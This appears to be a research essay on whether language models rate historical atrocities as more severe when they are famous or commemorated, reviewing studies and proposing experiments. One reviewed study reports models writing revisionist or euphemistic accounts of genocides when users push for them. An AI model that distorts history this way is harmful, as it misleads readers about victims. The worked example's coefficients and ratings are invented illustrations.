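If the new ratings are 8.5 and 8, the evidence has closed three quarters of the gap. The remaining half point may reflect a real difference in severity rather than bias, because the killers in Rwanda murdered a far larger share of the target group. For a matched pair, whose evidence points to similar severity, the gap should almost disappear.

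Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether evidence in the prompt changes a model's judgment of how severe an atrocity was. Research on other tasks suggests that the results would need careful interpretation, because a model may keep to what it learned in training whatever the prompt contains, or may change its answer in response to text that contains no evidence.

### When the prompt contradicts what a model has learned

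Most experiments on conflicts between the prompt and what a model learned in training use simple facts with one right answer. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models' answers did not follow the passage about 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, however, Jian Xie and colleagues wrote fluent new passages supporting wrong answers, and models gave those answers about 96 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the text, since a passage with one name replaced still contains details that fit the original name.

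Jeripity Venkata then tested the effects of the subject's fame and of the model having already given an answer. The experiment divided 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, into three groups by Wikipedia page views. Five models read a sentence stating a wrong answer. When the sentence came before the model had answered, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted it at least 97 per cent of the time, and fame made almost no difference. In another version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the sentence appeared. The table shows how often models then switched to the wrong answer.

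| Model | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 43% |

A model may therefore change its judgment less if a user asks which atrocity was worse and then pastes in evidence than if the user supplies the evidence at the start. The difference should be largest for famous events. However, the sentences in this experiment were false, and models are more accurate about famous facts, so their resistance was often justified. It would be a fault only if the new evidence were better than what the model had learned.

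Instructions had a larger effect than fame. In a further test with 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When asked to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed the false sentence between 6 per cent (GPT-5.5) and 71 per cent (DeepSeek V3) of the time.

Experts dispute death tolls, unlike film credits. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which models resisted supplied text more when a fact was changeable or disputed. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used mostly stable facts and measured changeability by edits to a subject's database entry. Models may therefore resist supplied text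 about disputed death tolls, as they did with the facts in the earlier experiments.

Supplied documents can also contradict each other, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes from a conflict with the model's memory. According to research that Jeripity Venkata reviews, models then tend to follow the passage that matches their memory. Given several estimates for Rwanda, a model may repeat the one that appeared most often in its training data. The same review cites a finding that even an irrelevant passage made models drop a learned answer in over 60 per cent of cases. A gap between two severity ratings could therefore shrink simply because the added text disrupted the model's recall.

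### Forecasting wars with and without recent data

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether uneven news coverage affects how models reason about current wars, and whether data in the prompt helps. The study covers 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. It combines article counts from GDELT, a database of news coverage, with event counts from ACLED, a register of political violence and protest:

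attention ratio = average monthly English-language articles / average monthly conflict events

Myanmar had the fewest articles per event recorded by ACLED, at 0.29, and Israel had the most, at 63.9, which Nemkova reports as a 224-fold gap. This ratio measures attention relative to violence, so it differs from corpus frequency. Ukraine had the most articles, 1.1 million, but a ratio of only 4.21 because ACLED recorded 266,664 events there.

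For each country and month, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o predicted whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130 per cent of the recent level. The first prompt gave only the country's name and the dates. The second also gave the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months.

Nemkova compared the models with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, without giving it the country's name. The regression used eleven measures of the most recent 30 days, such as total deaths and whether violence was rising. Nemkova trained it on the earliest 60 per cent of months in each country and tested every method on the remaining 660 cases, including 132 real escalations.

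The scores use F1, which combines precision (here the share of predicted escalations that happened) with recall (the share of real escalations that the method predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method that always predicts escalation has a recall of 1 and a precision of 132/660, or 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.333. The table groups the countries by attention ratio (up to 2, from 2 to 10, and above 10).

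| Method | Low attention | Middle | High attention | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, name and dates only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, name and dates only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

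Adding event counts to the prompt lowered both models' overall scores. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and that evidence in the prompt cannot correct this. *Invisible Conflicts*, a conference abstract on the same research, gives different scores but also reports that, once given the counts, both models did worse in low-attention countries than if they had always predicted escalation.

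### Does the experiment show that evidence fails?

Much of the fall in F1 came from the models predicting fewer escalations. The published rates imply that Llama made about 456 such predictions without the event counts and 201 with them, while GPT-4o went from about 273 to 154. Predicting escalation more often tends to raise F1 here, as the score for always predicting it shows. Precision, the share of escalation predictions that were correct, also fell, from 24 to 21 per cent for Llama and from 25 to 16 per cent for GPT-4o. Random guesses would be right 20 per cent of the time.

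The evidence was also thin, consisting of three monthly totals from before the 30 days that the regression used. It did not include deaths, although the question was about them. The regression was fitted to 968 earlier cases, while the language models were given no examples. Nemkova acknowledges that fuller data might have helped the models. The experiment is good evidence that a few bare numbers do not help a model much, but it tells us little about the effect of a proper summary of an atrocity.

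Even the bare numbers sometimes improved the models' scores. In Myanmar, the country with the least attention, Llama's F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.50 and GPT-4o's from 0.18 to 0.75, though Myanmar had only three escalations. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, both models' F1 scores fell to zero.

An earlier experiment by Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, gave GPT-4 richer evidence (a news summary and twelve weeks of death counts) before the model forecast the next month's deaths. With this evidence, its average error fell from 176 to 97 deaths in Iran, barely changed in Sudan, and rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia. The tables repeat some figures across different models and conditions, so these results deserve little weight.

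Nemkova's claim about high-attention countries rests on five escalations in 120 cases, four in Iran and one in Israel. GPT-4o predicted none of them. But Belarus and Poland, which had almost no armed conflict, made up half of this group, and a model that always predicted no escalation was right in the other 115 cases.

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the low-attention countries, which include Yemen, Somalia and South Sudan. It also predicted escalation every time for Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, and Israel had the highest attention ratio of all. Nemkova attributes the result for low-attention countries to scarce coverage, but a reputation as a war zone fits the predictions for both groups better.

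Scarce coverage of a place does not necessarily lead a model to rate it as less violent. If most of a model's training text about South Sudan concerns war, the model may predict war there even if that text is scarce. The content of coverage may matter more than its volume, and the same could apply to historical harms.

Both models date from 2024, and forecasting next month's deaths is a different task from judging a completed event. A model can wrongly predict a trend from event counts and still correctly rank half a million deaths above 20,000.

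### When context changes a verdict

Safety judgments are closer to severity ratings, because they also require a model to decide how harmful something is. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), 13 models judged whether requests to a chatbot were safe, with and without a note explaining unfamiliar terms. One set contained 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which required local knowledge. The other contained 194 English requests that mentioned words or events from after July 2024, when the training data for many of the models ended.

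When the judges received a note, they kept their verdicts on over 70 per cent of requests in the multilingual set. The notes brought no consistent improvement there, probably because most judges already understood the local terms. In the set with new terms, the judges changed about twice as many verdicts, and the notes raised F1 by an average of 0.06.

Alloula and colleagues also checked how often the rarest meaningful word in each request appears in FineWeb, a large web corpus. The judges changed their verdict more often when that word was rarer. The link was imperfect, since some common words with new meanings produced many changes and others produced none. But it fits the results from Jeripity Venkata, where supplied text had more influence when a model had learned less.

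Judges were often right to keep a verdict, because the notes explained a request without changing whether it was safe. A judge that already understood the request had no reason to change its answer. Similarly, a good summary should change a model's rating of the Gukurahundi more than its rating of the Holocaust, because the model already knows most of what a Holocaust summary would contain. The size of each change is therefore weak evidence of bias, and the gap that remains between the ratings once the model has good evidence about both events is more informative.

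### Changing an answer without adding evidence

A model's account of an atrocity can also change a great deal without new evidence in the prompt. In *Preserving Historical Truth*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events in 45 countries. Each entry pairs a factual account with a documented revisionist one, such as a government's denial. For each event, they created requests for 11 kinds of text, including a textbook chapter, a museum label, a fact check and a social media post.

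Five models answered two versions of these requests. One version neutrally asked for accurate information, and the other pushed for the revisionist account, for instance by asking the model to defend a country against false accusations. Three other language models judged whether each answer matched the factual account. The table shows the share of answers that at least two of them judged did not match.

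| Model | Neutral request | Revisionist request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The second version changed what the user wanted to hear but left the known facts about the event the same. When a rating changes after a user adds text, the cause may therefore be the user's opinion rather than any evidence in the text. Compliance also doesn't establish belief, since a model that writes a nationalist speech on request might still give an accurate death toll if asked directly.

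The neutral requests are more relevant to severity, because the judges had to fail answers that minimised an event or used euphemisms for it. Of GPT-4.1-mini's failed answers, 54.5 per cent left out or softened the worst facts. Ortu and colleagues give the example of a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict". Short or persuasive formats, such as social media posts and museum labels, produced more failures than fact checks and textbook chapters.

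Failure rates also varied by country. They were 38 per cent for the 50 events in Guinea and 11 per cent for the 75 in Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models have fewer good English sources on Guinea. The German events are also much better known, so fame could explain the gap, but so could differences in the kinds of events. The numbers for most countries are too small to interpret. Rwanda's rate of 22 per cent and Indonesia's of 5 per cent, for example, are each based on a single event.

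The scores are rough. No professional historians helped write or check the accounts, and the three judges agreed on about 78 per cent of their pass-or-fail decisions. One of the paper's five sample entries, on Japanese textbooks, uses the same text for both its factual and revisionist versions. These faults could distort comparisons between countries but are unlikely to explain a rise from 14 to 95 per cent.

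Single phrases can have a similar effect. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked models to sort reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles and violence against civilians. In the Nigerian reports, adding the word "unprovoked" changed 21 per cent of the labels and "using excessive force" changed 19 per cent, while neutral edits changed 4 per cent. Neither phrase had a clear effect in the Cameroonian reports. "Violating human rights" changed 67 per cent of labels there, but the researchers tried it only six times.

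These phrases carry some information, since an unprovoked attack is less likely to be a battle, but they give a conclusion without describing what anyone did. The general-purpose models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, and larger models may be steadier. Two models that the researchers had trained on African conflict reports also changed far fewer labels. Still, if only one of two evidence summaries contains such phrases, they could raise that event's rating even when the facts are equally grave.

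### Supplying documents

Retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, should help most when a model never learned the facts. But it may not remove the effect of fame. When Gu and colleagues gave small models a passage containing the answer, the effect weakened but did not disappear.

A search is also likely to return more material on Rwanda than on Indonesia. That imbalance could affect the comparison, because the amount of material influences a model's answer. In research that Jeripity Venkata reviews, models given 50 to 100 passages gave their memorised answer less than 3.6 per cent of the time. A user comparing two atrocities should therefore give the model the same number of documents about each, covering the same dimensions in plain language.

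Instructing a model to use only the documents in the prompt should make them influence its judgment more than the event's fame does. It also stops the model from checking the documents against what it already knows, so a model that follows the instruction will repeat a false death toll as readily as a true one. On narrow questions about deaths or population shares, most current models should get close to the right answer if they are given documents and reason in writing. Judgments of overall severity are harder to correct this way, because no document can settle how much weight to give intent relative to suffering.

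### Scoring against stated criteria

A user could instead give the model a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. Rubrics have had modest effects in other tasks. When three models judged answers in *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), adding a rubric changed their accuracy by between −0.25 and +3.28 percentage points on ordinary samples. The paper also found that models tend to give similar scores on different criteria, even when an answer is clearly weaker on some. A model that rates Rwanda highly for intent might therefore rate it too highly for lasting damage.

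Models may also ignore criteria that differ from what they learned. Alloula and colleagues gave their safety judges altered definitions, such as one that made all sexual content unsafe and all mentions of self-harm safe. In the multilingual set, the new definitions required the judges to change over 15 per cent of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5 per cent. Most of the judges easily applied an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe, so they could follow instructions but had difficulty when a definition conflicted with their training.

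The judges followed the altered definitions more than twice as well when the prompt used the neutral labels "category 1" and "category 2" instead of "unsafe" and "safe". An equivalent for atrocities, apparently untested, would be to avoid words such as "severity" and "genocide" and ask for separate scores on defined scales. The user would then combine the scores using weights chosen in advance.

The layout of a rubric can itself introduce errors. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria and possible scores affects ratings, and that averaging over a few random orders reduces the problem for most models. The effects of worked examples are less predictable. When Muki and Owolabi increased the number of examples from three to five, Llama's tendency to label battles as violence against civilians almost disappeared, but OLMo's became much stronger.

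### Removing the names

If fame influences a model through an event's name, removing the name should weaken that influence. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, measured the effect of removing names, using genes instead of events. Claude models ranked the 20 best drug targets among 100 genes for each of four cancers, using only a table of biological measurements. One version of the table named the genes, and the other used codes such as "Gene_088".

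On average, 16 per cent of the top 20 differed between the two versions. Well-known genes tended to rank higher when the prompt included their names. KRAS, a famous cancer gene, rose from fifth to first in colorectal cancer, and the model's justification used facts from outside the table about existing drugs. The lists differed most, by five genes in 20, for the cancer with the weakest signals in the data, and least where the data clearly separated the genes. Cuccarese then had a model rank 500 large American companies as investments, and about seven of the top 20 changed when the prompt included the companies' stock-market symbols.

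The cancer rankings came from single runs, so chance may explain some of the differences. Hiding the names also did not make the rankings more accurate, since both versions found the same number of proven drug targets. Names can carry useful information, such as the fact that drugs against KRAS exist, which is relevant when choosing a target. In severity judgments, too, a name can bring in relevant facts that a short summary leaves out.

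The effect of hiding names varies widely across other tasks. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), it sharply changed the judges' scores for biomedical records but hardly affected them for general subjects. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing names with codes badly hurt performance on questions about retrieved documents, because the questions depended on who or what the documents described.

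Atrocities are also hard to disguise. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) notes that a description such as "the 44th President" of a certain country can identify its subject without a name. Most models will associate a summary that mentions machetes, radio broadcasts and 100 days of killing with Rwanda. Taking those details out would hide the event but also remove evidence about planning and cruelty. Removing names should therefore work best for narrow questions, such as which of two groups lost a larger share of its members. A model needs only the death toll and size of each group to answer that, and rounding the figures can keep even a famous event from being obvious.

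## How to test the question directly

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a regression testing whether corpus frequency or commemoration predicts how severe language models rate historical harms to be. In the nearest study, *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They asked the models to score each item's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and to choose the more popular of two items.

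For the larger model, the rank correlation with corpus frequency was 0.80 for the pairwise choices and 0.75 for the direct scores. The researchers selected only the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent items of each type, which tends to raise a correlation. The pairwise correlation was 0.51 among the frequent items alone and 0.31 among the rare ones. Frequency is also a reasonable guide to popularity, so relying on it is not a mistake. Mozafari and colleagues left events to future work.

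Other studies cover different parts of the question. *Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* (2025) compares model and human scores for the severity of particular groups' oppression, and reports that the models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it. Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, had models retell 197 historical events but measured caricature. Makhortykh and colleagues recorded moral language about atrocities without asking for ratings, and Guey and colleagues measured commemoration of inventors.

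*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) includes a similar regression on single words, using reward models, which score possible answers during post-training. More frequent words got higher scores even after the researchers controlled for sentiment, and even when the prompt was to name the worst thing. A test of severity should therefore include both "Which event was worse?" and "Which event was less bad?", because a model biased toward familiar names would choose the famous event both times.

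### Choosing the events

Researchers should draw events from existing datasets, because a list of atrocities made from memory will mostly contain famous ones. They should publicly register their selection rule before they test any model. Guey and colleagues fixed their rule in advance but did not register it.

*Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) identifies 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017 in which an organised armed force killed at least 25 members of a group in a year, intending to destroy the group or make it fear for its survival. The targeted groups include political as well as ethnic and religious ones. Butcher and colleagues searched specialist literature for obscure cases such as the Gukurahundi. Australian National University's *About the Targeted Mass Killing dataset* describes an update to 2022. For the largest cases, *How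 very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) covers all 43 atrocities since 1945 with at least 50,000 civilian deaths.

Tolls from these two datasets are not interchangeable. According to Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies*, the tolls for cases with at least 50,000 deaths include people whom perpetrators held in camps and denied the means to live. Butcher and colleagues count only direct killing.

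*Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025) describes a catalogue of famines and episodes of mass starvation since 1870 that each killed at least 100,000 people. That threshold excludes some of the worst cases by share of the population. The starvation of the Herero and Nama in German South West Africa killed an estimated 40,000 to 80,000 people, more than half of the population. The 1980 famine in Karamoja, Uganda, killed up to 21 per cent of the population.

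The project also has a supplementary list of smaller famines, but it includes only "well-known" ones. Adding it would make fame seem to be associated with low death tolls, because the test would include small famines only if they were famous.

To choose events, researchers could take every mass killing with at least 10,000 deaths and every famine in the main catalogue, then sort them into bands by death toll. Within each band, they would draw equal numbers of events from four groups, which combine high or low corpus frequency with much or little commemoration. Events with many memorials but few mentions, or many mentions but no memorials, will be scarce, but they are especially valuable because they help separate the effects of commemoration and frequency.

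### Coding severity, evidence and fame separately

Researchers should record a low, best and high estimate for each death toll, as Butcher and colleagues do. A narrow range does not always mean the toll is certain. Vesco and colleagues show that 76 per cent of the 293,658 events in the Uppsala register of organised violence have a single estimate from a trusted source, so the low, best and high figures are identical. The best estimate also depends on the rule used to choose it. After de Waal and colleagues switched from the lowest credible estimate to the most credible one, their figure for China's Great Leap famine rose from 25 million to 36 million.

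The other dimensions need their own codes. Butcher and colleagues record intent separately from deaths, with one yes-or-no indicator for public statements that a group is the target and another for systematic preparation, such as separating people by identity. Researchers would add codes for the share killed, suffering and lasting damage.

Researchers could score documentation from 0 to 4, giving one point each for a demographic study of the toll, court findings, open archives and a large collection of testimony. Counting books instead would mostly measure how much people discuss the event. Documentation may be poorest for the worst events, since De Waal and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that "the worse the humanitarian emergency, the worse the data".

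Commemoration could be measured as the number of markers that honour the victims, similar to the marker count for inventors. Corpus frequency should count mentions of an event under all its names in an open training corpus. Wikipedia page views are a poor substitute. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) points out that views of English articles make an event look minor if it was enormous locally but little noticed abroad. Attention can also split between related articles, such as one on a killing and another on the protests that followed. That adds noise, which biases the estimated effect of attention towards zero.

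One group of people should code severity and another should code fame, and both should finish before anyone sees the models' answers. Otherwise a coder who knows that an event is famous may give it a higher score for suffering.

### Collecting the judgments

For each event, the researchers ask the model for a severity rating from 0 to 10, overall and on each dimension. In separate conversations, they ask for the death toll and have the model compare pairs of events, presenting each pair in both orders. They repeat every question several times and record refusals as results. If a model refuses mainly when a question involves a famous event, discarding the refusals would remove the events that matter most to the test.

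Pairwise choices are useful because raters can compare two things without agreeing on what a 7 means. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites research in which scores from people's pairwise comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a single scale. It gives every event a strength, γ, and assumes that

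P(event i ranks above event j) = γi / (γi + γj)

If one event has three times the strength of another, the model should choose it in 75 per cent of comparisons between the two. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have extended the formula to allow ties, which would cover answers such as "neither was worse". Another term can account for a preference for the event named first.

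Sixty events make 1,770 pairs, or 3,540 questions if each pair is asked in both orders, before any repeats. Comparing every pair in a larger set takes many more prompts. Mozafari and colleagues put the number for their comparisons at about 4.8 million. However, a sample of the pairs can be enough. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reviews a study in which Bradley–Terry scores and simple win rates were almost equally good with all comparisons, while Bradley–Terry did slightly better with only a subset.

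Researchers can also use a model's death-toll estimates to check its answers to "which killed more people?". Lehmann and colleagues predicted each model's choices in two ways, from its own numerical estimates and from surface cues such as popularity and the order of the names. The surface cues predicted the smallest models' choices better. Researchers could run the same test on atrocities and count how often a model picks the more famous event even though its own estimates give the other event a higher death toll.

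### The regression

The researchers then fit one equation across all events:

severity score = b0 + b1 × ln(deaths) + b2 × documentation + b3 × ln(frequency) + b4 × commemoration + error

The severity score can be the average rating or ln(γ), the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry strength. Because deaths and frequency enter as logarithms, equal multiples have equal effects. Each coefficient describes the effect of one variable when the others stay the same:

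- b0 sets the baseline and has no interest of its own.
- b1 is the effect of size. Ten times as many deaths raise the score by 2.3 × b1, because ln(10) is 2.3.
- b2 is the effect of one more point of documentation.
- b3 is the effect of corpus frequency. A value above zero means that a model rates often-mentioned events as more severe than equally deadly ones with fewer mentions.
- b4 is the effect of one more commemoration marker on events with equal frequency, so it captures what memorials and ceremonies add beyond the number of mentions, such as solemn language.

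Suppose the score is ln(γ) and b3 is 0.1. An event with 100 times as many mentions as another then scores 0.46 higher, since ln(100) is 4.6. If the two events are otherwise alike, the model chooses the famous one 61 per cent of the time:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.46)) = 0.61

A second version of the regression would replace the published death tolls with the model's own estimates. If b3 is positive with the published tolls but close to zero with the model's estimates, fame affects ratings mainly by changing the toll the model recalls.

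### What can go wrong

Events with many memorials usually have many mentions too, which makes b3 and b4 hard to separate. If commemoration and log frequency correlate at 0.8, and neither is related to the other variables, the variance of both estimates rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.8²) = 2.8

The margins of error become about 1.7 times as wide. Researchers would need about 111 events to match the precision of 40 events with no correlation. Asking a model the same questions thousands of times would not help, because the number of events limits the regression's precision. Conley and Hazlett's 43 cases would probably be too few on their own.

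Commemoration can raise a severity rating by producing evidence, so a regression that holds documentation constant leaves out that part of its effect. It can also bias the estimate of the remaining effect. If two events are equally documented but only one has had official support, people may have investigated the other because it was unusually cruel. Unless the severity codes capture that cruelty, b4 will be too low.

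Leaving documentation out of the regression has the opposite risk, since a model may rate a well-documented event as more severe because it has learned more about what happened. Researchers should report both versions. They could also count only the evidence that existed before the first memorial or official day, because later commemoration cannot have produced it. Leaving out corpus frequency would show the total effect of commemoration, including the effect of the extra text it generates.

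Errors in recorded death tolls can make a language model seem to favour famous events even if it responds only to true size. If larger atrocities receive more mentions, the estimated effect of log frequency will include some of the effect of true size. A statistical model that treats each true toll as unknown, with a range of plausible values, reduces this problem.

Matched pairs avoid some assumptions of the regression, but events matched only on deaths can still differ greatly in other ways, such as intent or the share of the group killed. Researchers should require the events in each pair to have overlapping death tolls, similar shares of the group killed, the same intent codes and similar documentation. They should also match on suffering and lasting damage as far as the evidence allows. Few pairs may meet all these criteria, so the regression is still useful for the other events.

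### Four ways of presenting an event

Changing what the prompt contains gives stronger evidence than the regression alone, because the researchers control the change. They would collect ratings and pairwise choices under four conditions:

| Condition | What the model sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | The event's usual name and dates | Everything the model associates with the name |
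| Name with facts | The name and a summary covering every dimension of severity | How much the name still matters once the evidence is available |
| Facts without the name | The same summary without names of people or places | The judgment from the stated facts |
| Invented events | A fictional atrocity with the same facts but different descriptions of its fame | The effect of fame when the model has learned nothing about the event |

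Research on news suggests that supplying facts may only partly remove the effect of wording. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), headlines that combined emotional wording with an approximate number raised four models' severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale. Supplying the full article reduced the bias by 54 to 80 per cent, but every model still rated the event as more severe than it did with a neutral headline. That experiment tested wording in the prompt, whereas an event's name evokes associations learned in training.

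For the invented events, the researchers would write one description of a massacre and add different sentences about its fame. In one version, the country might hold a day of mourning every year, and in another, the massacre might have no memorial. The researchers would use separate sentences to vary whether newspapers often mention the massacre. They would assign all these sentences at random, so commemoration and frequency would not be correlated with each other or with severity.

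Researchers should also vary the countries named in the description, or leave them out. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares models' answers about the same conduct after swapping the aggressor and the victim. In one example about the abuse of children, the answer discussed genocide when Azerbaijan was the aggressor, but not when the roles were reversed.

The invented events are a limited test because the prompt can only tell the model how famous they are. The model has not seen their names thousands of times in training, and that kind of familiarity may affect its ratings differently. Stating that nobody remembers a massacre might even raise its severity rating, because it suggests a cover-up.

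### Adding commemoration to the training text

A training experiment could create real familiarity. Researchers would take a saved copy of an open model and continue its training on text about invented massacres, all with equally detailed factual accounts. They would assign each massacre at random to one of three groups:

- The first group gets no further text.
- The second gets commemorative text, such as speeches, announcements of ceremonies and notices about school visits.
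- The third gets equally many neutral mentions, such as index entries and travel directions.

The added text must contain no death tolls, descriptions of violence or other new facts. A second copy of the model would be trained with the same massacres assigned to different groups, so that one particularly shocking story could not explain the result. All copies would then get identical post-training. The experiment would follow Nadkarni and colleagues' method of changing documents and retraining from a saved copy.

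If neutral mentions raise severity ratings, frequency has an effect by itself, and if commemorative text raises them further, its content matters too. Researchers could then remove words such as "horrific" from the commemorative speeches and retrain the model to see whether those words were responsible. They should also ask the model for the death tolls, because repeated mentions might raise ratings by helping it recall the original account. Including the full facts in the rating prompt would show whether any effect remains.

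Even ceremonial text contains some evidence of severity, since a national day of mourning suggests that something grave happened. But the model will already have been trained on the facts, so the ceremony should change its judgment very little. Cost is a larger limitation, because researchers can afford many training runs only with fairly small models, which probably rely more on surface cues than the strongest models of 2026 do.

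### Rwanda and Indonesia as a worked example

The coding for Rwanda in 1994 and Indonesia in 1965–66 shows how the method would treat two real events.

| | Rwanda | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 491,000 to 662,000 Tutsi | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Share of the group killed | About 75% | 2% to 29% |
| Documentation, out of 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Commemoration markers, out of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The lower Rwandan toll comes from McDoom and the higher one from Verpoorten. McDoom separates the genocide from other violence in Rwanda during the same weeks, including reprisals against Hutu civilians and the deaths of combatants, so the range covers only Tutsi victims. The Rwandan share comes from Human Rights Watch. For Indonesia, the tolls range from the usual estimate to the human rights commission's upper figure. The lowest share divides the smaller toll by the size of the whole communist movement, and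 the highest divides the larger toll by the number of party members alone. The documentation scores are rough judgments for illustration.

The five markers are a national day for the victims, a United Nations day, a major public memorial or museum, a place in the school curriculum and official acknowledgement by the state. Rwanda has all five, including a period of mourning that begins on 7 April and the Kigali Genocide Memorial. Indonesia gets one point because President Joko Widodo acknowledged the 1965–66 killings in January 2023 and expressed regret. Its official day for the murdered generals does not count as a day for the victims.

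Rwanda and Indonesia would not work as a matched pair because, although their death tolls overlap, the share of the population killed and the documentation differ too much. Both can still be included in the regression with the other events. The calculation below uses the geometric midpoint of each toll range, about 570,000 for Rwanda and 707,000 for Indonesia. The coefficients are invented, and so is the assumption that the corpus mentions Rwanda 20 times as often as Indonesia.

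| Variable | Invented coefficient | Rwanda minus Indonesia | Effect on the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(deaths) | 0.5 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Documentation | 0.1 | 2 | +0.20 |
| ln(frequency) | 0.1 | 3.0 | +0.30 |
| Commemoration | 0.05 | 4 | +0.20 |
| Total | | | +0.59 |

A gap of 0.59 means that the model would choose Rwanda as more severe 64 per cent of the time. Without the effects of frequency and commemoration, the gap would be 0.09 and the model would choose Rwanda 52 per cent of the time. But this equation contains no term for the share killed, which is the clearest reason to rank Rwanda higher. If commemorated events generally involved larger shares, the estimated effect of commemoration would wrongly include some of the effect of share. The full test should therefore also include share, intent and the other dimensions as variables.

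The next table gives invented ratings for the conditions that use real events.

| Condition | Rwanda | Indonesia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 9.4 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Name with facts | 9.2 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Facts without the name | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

The gap in ratings disappears when the names are removed. Rwanda's fame may have raised its rating, but the name may also have supplied a fact missing from the summaries. Suppose the summaries gave the tolls, the duration and the methods of killing, but not the share of each group that died. The name "Rwanda" would let the model recall the share of Tutsi who were killed, and the higher rating could have been correct. Removing the name would remove that information along with any effect of fame.

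The researchers would ask the model which facts influenced its rating when it saw the name. They would check those facts, add the accurate ones to the summary, and cover the same points in the summary for Indonesia. If the ratings without names then became 9.1 and 8.5, most of the 0.7-point gap would have come from missing facts. If those ratings stayed equal and the gap remained when names were included, fame would be a much stronger explanation. A model's account of its own reasons may be incomplete, so a historian should also look for relevant facts that the summary omits.

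A fuller summary also makes the event easier to recognise, so after the rating the researchers should ask the model to guess the event, and should separately analyse the ratings where it guessed correctly. They could also reverse the fame by inventing two massacres, one with Indonesia's facts that is commemorated in museums and one with Rwanda's facts that is obscure. A model that judges by the facts should rate each massacre nearly the same whether or not it is famous.

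### What the results would mean

No single condition can settle the question, but some combinations of results would be hard to explain in more than one way.

| Results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A gap between matched events appears with names only and closes when the prompt adds facts | The model recalls too little about the less famous event |
| A gap between matched events remains with full facts, closes without names, and invented events get higher ratings when the prompt calls them famous | Popularity bias |
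| The model gives a higher toll for the obscure event but names the famous one as deadlier | The model uses fame as a shortcut instead of comparing its own figures |
| Neutral mentions raise ratings in the training experiment, and commemorative text adds nothing further | Familiarity with the name matters more than solemn language |
| Commemorative text raises ratings and neutral mentions do not | The content of commemoration matters more than the number of mentions |
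| Frequency and commemoration predict ratings together, but neither has a clear effect of its own | The events cannot separate the two influences |
| Obscure events get higher ratings than famous ones of similar severity | The model may overestimate their tolls, or may overcorrect for fame |

The results could also differ between types of question. If fame affected pairwise choices but not ratings of single events, the bias might appear only when a user makes the model choose between events. If fame affected ratings of overall severity but not of any individual dimension, the model might be giving more weight to whichever dimension favours the famous event.

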